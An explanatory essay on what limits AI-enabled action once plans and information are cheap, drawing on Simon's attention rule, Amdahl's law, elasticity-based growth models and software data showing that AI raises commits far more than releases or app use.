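# What Limits AI-Enabled Action When Information and Plans Are Abundant

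## What becomes scarce when AI makes information and plans cheap

AI-enabled action is action that people take with the help of AI systems, such as when a company ships software that an AI system wrote, or a city digs up a street based on an AI system's analysis. The analysis, code, reports and plans for such projects are now very easy to produce, but most of the other things the projects need are not. Somebody still has to decide what is worth doing and make sure the work is right, other people have to read it and agree to it, and digging up a street takes about as long as it ever did. Asking what limits AI-enabled action means asking which of these remaining inputs is holding up a given project, and what would happen if there were more of it.

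This way of thinking is older than modern AI. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on how organisations make decisions, set it out in "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a talk he gave in a symposium series that Johns Hopkins University and the Brookings Institution held in 1969–70. Greenberger (1971) published the edited record in *Computers, communications, and the public interest*.

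### Simon's rule for systems that handle information

Information uses up people's attention, the limited time and thought they can give to what reaches them. Simon therefore wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) reprints the passage and a less famous one, in which Simon argued that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He told friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them with their reading time included, and the sum alarmed them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

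Simon concluded from this that an information-processing system, whether a computer or a new department, reduces the demands on other people's attention only if it produces less information than it receives in their place, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, which quotes this rule from page 42 of the printed talk, also gives Simon's two ways of satisfying it. The system can receive and store material that other people would otherwise have had to take in, or it can turn that material into something that takes less time to read. Simon thought designers should start from how much information a system will keep away from people, rather than from what it will supply, as they normally do.

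His cautionary example was a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind on incoming dispatches when world events were busy. The ministry bought much faster line printers, but apparently nobody had asked whether the officials, including the minister, could handle the larger volume (quoted in Caulfield, 2018, *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*).

The rule can be applied by subtracting the hours a system takes up from the hours it saves. Suppose six managers each spend five hours a week reading site reports, for a total of thirty hours. A new system reads the reports and gives each manager a summary that takes twenty minutes to read. The managers now spend two hours in total, so the organisation gains twenty-eight. But if the system also sends each manager ten new analyses that take half an hour each, the total rises to thirty-two hours, two more than before.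 The total is also thirty-two if the system sends no new analyses but the managers distrust the summary and still read all the reports. An AI system that writes fluently and at length can easily take up more time than it saves, and so can a terse one that nobody can rely on.

The other speakers on the panel did not accept all of Simon's case. Karl Deutsch described attention as a cycle of noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. Interpretation needs memory, and Deutsch wanted organisations to keep some redundancy so that no single filter could lose something important. Caulfield sides with Deutsch, and the objection is valid because the subtraction counts the hours saved but not the harm from missing an item. Martin Shubik pointed out that extra detail can do harm. For example, someone can swindle unwary shareholders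 by giving them full accounts with footnotes they do not understand. Simon's own defence against this was a rule from his father never to sign while the salesman is in the room, which at least lets a person put off the decision when they have more information than they can process.

### Costly inputs and limiting inputs

Simon's question about what an abundant thing uses up applies to other inputs as well as attention. A *bottleneck*, which economists call a "binding constraint", is the input or stage whose expansion would raise the final result, while more of the others would add little. A *complement* is an input that becomes more valuable when another input becomes cheaper or more plentiful. For example, lettuce becomes more valuable when there are more rabbits.

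Cheap AI output has several likely complements. *Direction* means choosing and specifying goals and priorities for AI systems, and correcting course. *Verification* means checking whether an output is correct and is what somebody wanted. Another complement is the attention of audiences and of *gatekeepers*, the editors, regulators and others who must accept an output. *Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Many undertakings also need experiments, construction or legal permission.

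It is easy to mistake a costly input for a limiting one. Suppose a laboratory has spent most of its budget on a microscope, and the microscope stands idle every afternoon because a single technician prepares all the samples. The microscope dominates the accounts. Yet a second microscope would add no results, while another hour of the technician's time would add some. The test is to imagine one more unit of each input in turn, hold the others fixed, and work out how much the final result changes. In symbols, if the result R depends on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity to estimate for input i is

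R(…, xᵢ + 1, …) − R(…, xᵢ, …),

which economists call the marginal product of that input. What the laboratory has already paid for the input does not appear in it.

The test is fairer when it compares what the same sum of money would add through each input, since an hour of compute and an hour of an inspector's time are hardly comparable units. Its answer also holds only near the current mix of inputs. Once a second technician arrives, the microscope may well become the bottleneck. The test can also give the wrong answer when inputs work in pairs. An excavator and a driver each add nothing without the other, so someone who tries them one at a time will conclude that both are useless.

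Which input seems limiting also depends heavily on the final result being measured. If a software company counts lines of code, more AI will look like the limiting input almost indefinitely, but the limit may be quite different if it counts working features that customers use.

### What had become cheap by the end of 2026

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little or no human input. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses the ability of agents as a "50% time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent takes.

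In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured for an AI model was about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March a newer model had already reached about twelve. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update that used much longer test tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

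The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. Cotra's twelve-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. With an error of that size, "a week" could mean anything from two to eleven working days. Fithian also found that the jump from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than the jump from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

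Models' judgment has improved less, and for now choosing what to do is harder to hand over to them than doing it. METR had models design new evaluations, and its researchers, who scored them, considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, links the gap to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This method works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and less well where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. Two kinds of task are weak evidence about something as broad as judgment, and Cotra's experience is a reason not to assume that any such gap is permanent.

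People's time is also still scarce. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of its own workforce. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour of human work, and engineers were committing code at five times their rate of six months earlier. Yet interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Fortin writes for a company that sells AI software, but the figures come from Anthropic.

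By the one-more-unit test, agent capacity is probably not what limits those sessions, since an agent that already waits for four-fifths of a session has little use for more agent time. But the figures don't show whether another hour of human replies would have given Anthropic better products, because a code commit is only a step towards a product and some of the waiting sessions may not have been worth much. Other accounts also suggest that human attention is the limit. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, names reviewing as the next bottleneck in software. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes having more than fifty agent threads open on some days. He became faster but more tired, and is now rebuilding his work around deciding, though this is only one person's experience.

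Some of the scarce inputs may also shrink. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) applies Simon's question to artificial general intelligence and suggests that abundant intelligence will make expertise scarce, because people who can get expert advice from a machine have less reason to become experts. Simon's rabbits only consume the lettuce, whereas abundant intelligence would reduce the supply of expertise. The essay gives no measurements. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a related argument about verification, citing research that extended use of automated systems erodes the critical thinking people need to oversee agents. If they are right, an organisation that plans around its staff's present ability to check AI work is relying on an ability that is declining.

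### From plan to effect

The essay on abundance also claims that agents leave "motivation and will" as the only obstacles, then adds the physical world, which is a major exception. Between an idea and its effect, someone has to choose what to do, a person or an agent has to draft a detailed plan, someone has to check it, the people whose agreement counts have to accept it, and then someone has to act. Of these steps, agents have most reduced the effort of drafting. Deutsch's cycle of attention similarly went beyond reading and deciding to include carrying out the response and learning from it.

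In this invented example, which uses round numbers for easy arithmetic, a city is replacing its lead water pipes in batches. One batch takes 100 working days, and each stage starts only after the previous one finishes.

| Work on one batch | Working days | Step | Main input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing records and drafting the plan | 30 | Draft | Staff or agents, compute |
| Deciding between the options | 10 | Choose | Direction |
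| Checking the plan | 15 | Check | Verification |
| Getting the owners' consent | 15 | Win acceptance | Attention of the owners |
| Permits and digging | 30 | Act | Permission, construction |

This city's officials draft before they choose because they like to see worked-out options. In real projects, people take the steps in different orders and often repeat them.

If the city wants to finish one batch sooner, a day saved at any stage takes a day off the total, though even instant drafting would leave seventy days. Now suppose it wants to finish more batches in a year, and has one team at each stage, so that a new batch can enter a stage as soon as the last one leaves. It then completes a batch every thirty days, the pace of its two slowest stages. If agents cut drafting from thirty days to three, the city still completes a batch every thirty days, because permits and digging take as long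 as before. As with the Foreign Office's line printers, the faster stage only adds to the queue at the next one, where officials need ten days for each draft.

However, the agents' faster drafting has made a second digging crew more useful, which makes the two complements in the strict sense. Before the agents, a second crew (with permits to match) would have added nothing to the yearly total, because drafting also took thirty days. Now it would let the city finish a batch every fifteen days, doubling its output.

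### One project, one organisation, a whole economy

One owner who does not answer letters may hold up a single batch. The city can work on another street in the meantime, so his silence hardly affects its yearly total. The city's limits are the resources that all the batches share, such as the digging crews or the few officials who can make decisions. In *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien trace to Simon's 1947 work the idea that channelling managers' attention is a key function of an organisation, and they attribute the limits of rational decision-making largely to the "attentional bottleneck".

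Some remedies that work for one city or firm stop working at the scale of an economy. A city that is short of digging crews can hire them away from the next city. If every city tries this, they bid up wages, and pipe-laying speeds up only as firms train more crews or find quicker ways to dig. Similarly, one firm can rent more compute tomorrow, but all firms together can use only the chips that exist. Applying evidence from one scale to another therefore requires further argument. Anthropic's waiting agents are evidence about sessions inside one company with unusually good access to AI. They are weak evidence about what limits the software industry, and almost none about how fast a country can replace its pipes.

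## Calculating how far the remaining slow steps hold back the result

When one stage of a project becomes faster, the stages that stay slow limit how much faster the whole project can become. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. Amdahl's law, as people now call it, works for any sequence of stages. If a stage takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

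1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Here 1 − p is the share of the original time that the other stages still take, and p/k is the share that the faster stage now takes. In the city replacing its lead pipes, drafting takes 30 of the 100 days for one batch, so p is 0.3. If agents draft ten times faster, drafting takes 3 days and the batch takes 73, a speed-up of 1.37. Even instant drafting would leave 70 days, a speed-up of only 1.43. The first tenfold improvement saves 27 days, and further improvements in drafting can save at most 3 more.

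### When one input can partly replace another

In Amdahl's law, no amount of drafting can make up for missing digging. Many real inputs are more flexible than that. A builder with cheap analysis can use it to order less spare material, for example. Economists allow for this with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·X^ρ + b·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is the result, X is the amount of the input that is becoming cheap, and Z is the amount of everything else. The positive weights a and b express how much each input matters. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, a buyer minimizing costs will use about σ% more X for each unit of Z. The function has "constant elasticity" because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of X and Z.

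When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes Y = 1/(a/X + b/Z), which is Amdahl's law again. If X and Z are the speeds of two stages, a/X and b/Z are the times they take, and Y is the number of projects finished per unit of time. The slow input holds back the result more than in Amdahl's law when σ is below 0.5, and less when σ is above 0.5.

How much would the result grow if X became unlimited while Z stayed the same? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the answer from cost shares. They assume competitive markets, in which buyers pay for each input what its last unit adds. The share of total cost that goes to X is then s = a·(X/Y)^ρ, and the share that goes to Z is 1 − s = b·(Z/Y)^ρ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows. That leaves a result of b^(1/ρ)·Z. Dividing this by the old Y gives (1 − s)^(1/ρ), or

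new result / old result = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Suppose X accounts for half of all costs and σ is 0.25, roughly what researchers have measured in software. The exponent is then −1/3, and an unlimited supply of X multiplies the result by 1.26, a gain of only 26%. Most of that gain comes from the first doubling of X, which adds 21%.

| Cost share of the input that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 or more |
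| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no ceiling |
| 33% | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no ceiling |
| 50% | 1.26 | 2 | 8 | no ceiling |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling disappears at σ = 1 because the exponent grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Above 1, ρ is positive, so X^ρ keeps growing with X, and enough X can produce any result without more Z, even if X accounts for only 2% of costs.

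The table assumes that nobody moves money or people from X to Z, but a single firm can usually move them. If half its budget is freed up and it uses that money to buy twice as much Z at the old price, its result grows by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 1.26. A whole economy can make this shift only to the extent that the people whose work has become cheap can do the work that remains.

### Weak links in economic growth

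Growth economists use the same equation for a whole economy, with a long list of tasks in place of X and Z. With σ below 1, any task can become a *weak link*, a necessary task whose slowness or failure limits the output of the whole chain. Michael Kremer's 1993 weak-link model is named after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in a 2019 paper. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and make growth explode, but the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded unless AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

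Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, since someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

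In a talk with the same title in May 2026, Jones asked what would happen if we had infinite software today. He answered that we would be just 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP. But the formula gives 2% only if σ is 0.5. With a σ of 0.3, the value Jones uses in his work with Christopher Tonetti, the gain is 0.9%. Both figures count only the gain from having more of the software that people already buy. A program that replaced a warehouse's staff would also make warehouse work cheaper, and that work is not part of the 2%.

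Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives a larger case in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). If AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken as 50% of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19%. The formula gives the same number if σ is 0.2.

### Putting dates on the weak links

Jones and Tonetti also try to calculate how soon machines will take over more tasks, which these ceilings do not show. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to growth, because at that moment the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. A richer economy also spends more on research, and the new ideas improve the machines further.

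To fit the model to US data since 1950, they needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". They calculate from it that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation really went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

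Their σ of 0.3 has better support. It comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the σ between tasks must be lower than that. Spending on computers also suggests a σ below 1. When σ is below 1, an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, because buyers do not increase their use enough to make up for the lower price. Computers' share of income in US private business has fallen from about 4.3% at the height of the dot-com years to 3.0% now, while computing power has become vastly cheaper. A firm can look at its own AI spending in the same way, but it should expect a noisy answer, since spending may also rise because the firm is growing or its managers are enthusiastic.

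The March 2026 version of the paper has two scenarios:

- If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

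Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe a real economy, but they show growth accelerating well before that point. In newer runs that Jones presented in May, growth in the second scenario reaches 13%.

The dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti warned in the January version that the numbers would change, and the projected gain by 2060 has since fallen from 19% to 13%. A more reliable finding is that, in the slow scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever. For the next few decades, the result depends on how quickly machines take over tasks.

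Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for whether growth eventually explodes:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g.

Here h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), g is the growth of total output (3% a year), and x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is almost exactly 1 with the x for private business (1.7%) and about 2 with the x for the computer industry (4%). So a small error in ChatGPT's estimates could push Φ above 1 even in the slow scenario, although the explosion would still be a long way off.

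### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Agreement about AI progress would therefore not end the disagreement about growth.

In a July 2026 reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects a much higher x, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Past automation mostly came from machines built for one job, whereas AI systems now learn things that carry over from one task to another. The data that Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The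 blogger expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and robots to match a typical person at general work around the same time.

The point about old data is good, and AI has improved very quickly at cognitive tasks since those data were collected. The evidence about robots is thinner. The blogger relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come from software tasks, and simply claims that the pattern extends to physical work. The blogger also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. But a low σ has the same effect whatever the scarce input is, and in the same post the blogger expects limits such as energy to hold back growth after 2030.

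Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives other reasons to expect a faster pace. In the Jones and Tonetti model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks at once. Coey thinks companies would aim their research at the bottleneck tasks, because they stand to earn the most there. In the pipe example, once drafting is nearly free, an inventor has a much stronger reason to work on digging machines. Coey also notes that the model does not separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers, whose number could grow with investment while the human workforce grows slowly.

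All of these changes would probably make growth faster, but Coey's list does not show by how much. He has not built a model that includes them, and he admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Research aimed at a bottleneck may also fail, or may run into something that research cannot change, like a legal waiting period.

### Whether the elasticity stays the same

Most of these calculations use a single σ for all inputs, whatever their amounts. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, looked at how the economy coped when a third of the workforce went online during the Covid pandemic. His optimistic estimate of σ between remote and in-person work was 10, and his pessimistic estimate was 0.5. If AI increased the supply of remote work a thousandfold, output would be multiplied by 300 under the optimistic estimate and by 1.5 to 3 under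 the pessimistic one.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the pandemic evidence. It argues that the tasks that went online were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the rest, and that government stimulus was supporting output at the time. The reply also shows that σ can start high and then fall. Its example is an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Both kinds of firm need some remote and some in-person work and can hardly substitute one for the other, but customers readily switch from bricklaying to accounting. When remote work becomes cheap, the economy first shifts toward accounting, and σ looks very high. But accountants also need some in-person work, which becomes the bottleneck once most of the economy is accounting. In one version of the example, σ starts above 10, yet output levels off at 2.3 times its original level.

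This toy example shows that an elasticity measured from small changes may be badly wrong for a thousandfold one. Over time, however, capital can also become easier to substitute for labour. The 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use describes an economy in which machines do a fixed set of tasks. When firms can hand more tasks to machines, capital replaces labour more easily than 0.3 implies. Coey adds that people and machines often do a task jointly, in which case a better machine also makes the worker faster at the bottleneck. He also doubts that parameters fitted to the last forty years will still hold, because AI may change how scientists find and combine ideas.

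Calculating the ceiling for several values of σ is safer than relying on one. If a firm would make the same decision at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.75, it does not need a more precise estimate.

### When people rearrange the work

Both calculations also treat the stages as fixed, but organisations often regroup them once one takes little effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps and lets firms hand several neighbouring steps to AI as a "chain", with a person checking only the final output. For instance, a data scientist might have AI fetch and analyse the data and draft the report, then check only the report.

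Suppose a firm has three such steps, every check takes equally long and catches every mistake, and rerunning the AI costs nothing. If the AI gets each step right half the time, checking the steps separately takes six checks on average. Checking only the final result takes eight, because all three steps are right only one time in eight, so the firm is better off checking separately. If the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, separate checking takes 3.3 checks on average and checking only the final result takes 1.4. Somewhere between those two success rates, it becomes worthwhile to switch to a single check at the end, and the gains from better AI jump. An estimate based on speeding up the old steps one at a time would not predict that jump.

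Demirer and colleagues compared the typical order of steps in many occupations with data on how people use Claude. The steps that people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and people in occupations where the AI-suitable steps are scattered give fewer of them to AI. This fits the theory, but the order of the steps came from a GPT model, and the usage data measure where people use AI, not how much more they produce.

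The city can also use its agents to shorten other stages. If they spend nine days on the records instead of three, and rule out enough non-lead pipes to shorten the digging by ten days, the batch takes 69 days, which is below the 70-day limit for instant drafting. The yearly total also improves, because digging, the slowest stage, takes 20 days instead of 30. Amdahl's limit holds only if speeding up one stage leaves the others unchanged, and the best use of an abundant input is often to reduce the need for a scarce one. But if the agents keep to three days and write plans so long that checking takes 30 days instead of 15, the batch takes 88 days, and more than half of the time saved is lost.

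### Fixed workloads and misleading shares

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same amount of work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems. City officials who can draft plans quickly may likewise start planning for small streets that were never worth thirty days of analysis. The time saved on the old batches doesn't measure the value of these new plans, which might be very useful, or worthless if the crews never get to those streets.

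The longest stage is not always the best one to improve. Amdahl's law gives the most time that speeding up a stage could save, but not the cost of doing so. Suppose an official who visits the owners in person can get their consent in five days instead of fifteen, while cutting the digging from thirty days to twenty would require another crew. The visits are the better way to finish a single batch sooner, because they save the same ten days at a much lower cost. They don't increase the yearly total, which digging still limits.

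Cost shares mislead in a similar way, because the ceiling formula assumes that buyers pay for each input what its last unit adds. That is a reasonable approximation for many wages, but a poor one for things that have no market price, like a minister's attention. A crew might wait three weeks for a digging permit that costs the city only a small fee. The permit's cost share is close to zero, so the formula wrongly implies that even an unlimited supply of permits would add almost nothing.

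## Finding the slowest stage from data: what happened in software

The formulas for speed-ups and ceilings need the time or cost of each stage, and many organisations know neither. A more direct method is to compare each stage's output before and after AI arrives. If one stage now produces twice as much and the next produces only slightly more, the limit probably lies somewhere after the first.

Software is the best place to try this, because programmers' tools record almost every step with a name and a date. Four terms are needed to read the records:

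- A *commit* is a set of related code changes that a developer saves together with a short description.
- A *pull request* is a proposal to merge finished changes into a project's main code.
- *Review* is the step in which other developers read the proposed changes and either accept them or ask for revisions.
- A *release* is a numbered version of the software that the project publishes.

### From lines of code to releases

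In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents, from early 2025, write and edit whole files while the developer watches. "Async" agents, from May 2025, work on a task alone and then submit a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code.

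Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study because directly comparing developers who use AI with those who don't would be misleading. People often adopt a new tool when they are busy, and many apparent non-users use AI without leaving a public trace. The study paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted the tool, using the non-adopter's record from exactly one year earlier, when AI tools were rarer. The two had to be similarly active in the twelve weeks before the adoption date, and both had to be active on the date itself. The researchers then divided each person's weekly output by their own earlier average and measured how much the two differed.

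Developers' own commits rose by 259% in their first week with an agent, because new users experiment a lot. The figures below come from weeks 21 to 30, when the excitement had worn off.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
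| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases come from the last column. No single group of developers made 180% more commits, because that figure combines estimates from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure also has no separate estimate for async agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without async agents, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, so releases still grow only about a fifth as much as commits.

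These percentages give every developer equal weight, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from twenty to forty. With sync agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter 62%, but the most active quarter made about three-quarters of all the commits. Weighting each group by its commits lowers the gain from 109% to about 70%, which is a better guide to how much more code a whole team would write.

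The release figure may understate the true effect because Demirer and colleagues could include only developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, which left 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users. This excludes anyone who published a first program with an agent's help. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the gains for GitHub's sync agent and OpenAI's Codex were too small to distinguish from zero.

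The adopters may simply have been entering a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, and some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the 109% gain with sync agents, but probably not most of it.

It is harder to know whether the results apply to private code. In GitHub's internal data for November 2025, public traces identify only 24% of the people who use async agents. The identified users do 73% of their agent work in public, so public data cover most of their agent work but reveal little about the other three-quarters of users. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses a trained classifier to detect hidden use, looking for AI-written code in 80 million contributions to Python projects. However, those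 projects are also public, and the data end in 2024, before coding agents became common.

### How the elasticity of 0.25 follows from these figures

In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, each stage combines what it receives from the stage before with effort at the stage itself. The combination follows the constant-elasticity function, with σ as the elasticity of substitution. If a stage receives A times as much as before and its own effort stays the same, its output grows by a factor of

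(θ·A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ (theta) is roughly the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete figures alone, because autocomplete helps people write code and does nothing at the later stages. The 228% gain in lines of code means that A is 3.28. The formula turns this into a gain in files, which becomes the new A for commits, and so on up to releases. They assumed that θ and σ are the same at every stage and looked for the pair whose predicted gains came closest to the measured ones. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

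| Stage | Measured gain with autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

One set of figures can determine both θ and σ because they affect its shape differently. A lower θ makes the gain shrink faster at every stage, while a lower σ concentrates the loss at the first stage, as in the fall from 228% to 51%.

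The estimate of 0.25 for σ is less precise than it looks, because it depends on six numbers for one tool in its 2022 version. With σ set to 0.5, the best θ is about 0.56, and the formula's typical error in matching the measured growth factors rises from 4% to 6%. With σ set to 1, which would remove the ceiling, the typical error is 8%, and the formula predicts only 2% more releases instead of the measured 10%. A low elasticity therefore fits the data better, but 0.25 fits only somewhat better than 0.5. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the estimate as suggestive.

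With the fitted values, the formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, barely above the 9% it gives for autocomplete. But sync agents raised releases by 20%. If the model is roughly right, these agents must also be helping with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The limit on releases can therefore rise as tools take on more of the work between writing code and publishing it.

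### More apps, but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four software marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, monthly new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 in January 2025 and have since recovered to about 60,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

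For the first three stores, they also measured how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after launch, using ratings for Apple and downloads for the other two. Total use stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

There are two likely explanations. The extra apps may be poor, because AI makes it easy to publish something that nobody has properly tested or polished. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but people have no more time to look for them and store rankings have no more top spots. Either would result in more apps and flat use. Ratings can't show which explanation is right, since an app that nobody has found has no ratings. A store could find out by showing random visitors a mixture of new apps and equally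 unknown older ones, then checking which ones people keep using.

More new apps may be finding a small audience even though a growing share fails to. In early 2025, at most about 50,000 new Apple apps appeared each month, and 21% of them reached ten ratings, which is at most about 10,500 apps. If 14% of the 100,000 apps from April 2026 did so, that would be 14,000. The rising failure rate therefore does not establish Demirer and colleagues' conclusion that the extra apps have not helped people find ones that suit them better. People can also switch to a better app without spending more time on apps.

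### What changed inside companies

Public GitHub projects include a lot of hobby work, so data from companies are an important check. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code changes, calendars, and tasks (called "issues") in the project management program Jira. Chen and Stratton count an issue as finished when its code is in use.

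Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI tools early with companies that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security and legal approval takes, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. Permanent differences between companies don't bias the estimates, because the method compares changes over time. But if companies tended to adopt AI together with other reforms, the estimates would combine the effects of both.

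The figures have changed as new data came in. Chen and Stratton's August 2026 version uses data up to March. They revised the paper on 14 November. The software writer Woodruff (2026) summarised the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After adopting AI agents | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies in the data | 718 | 655 |
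| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished issues | No clear change, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

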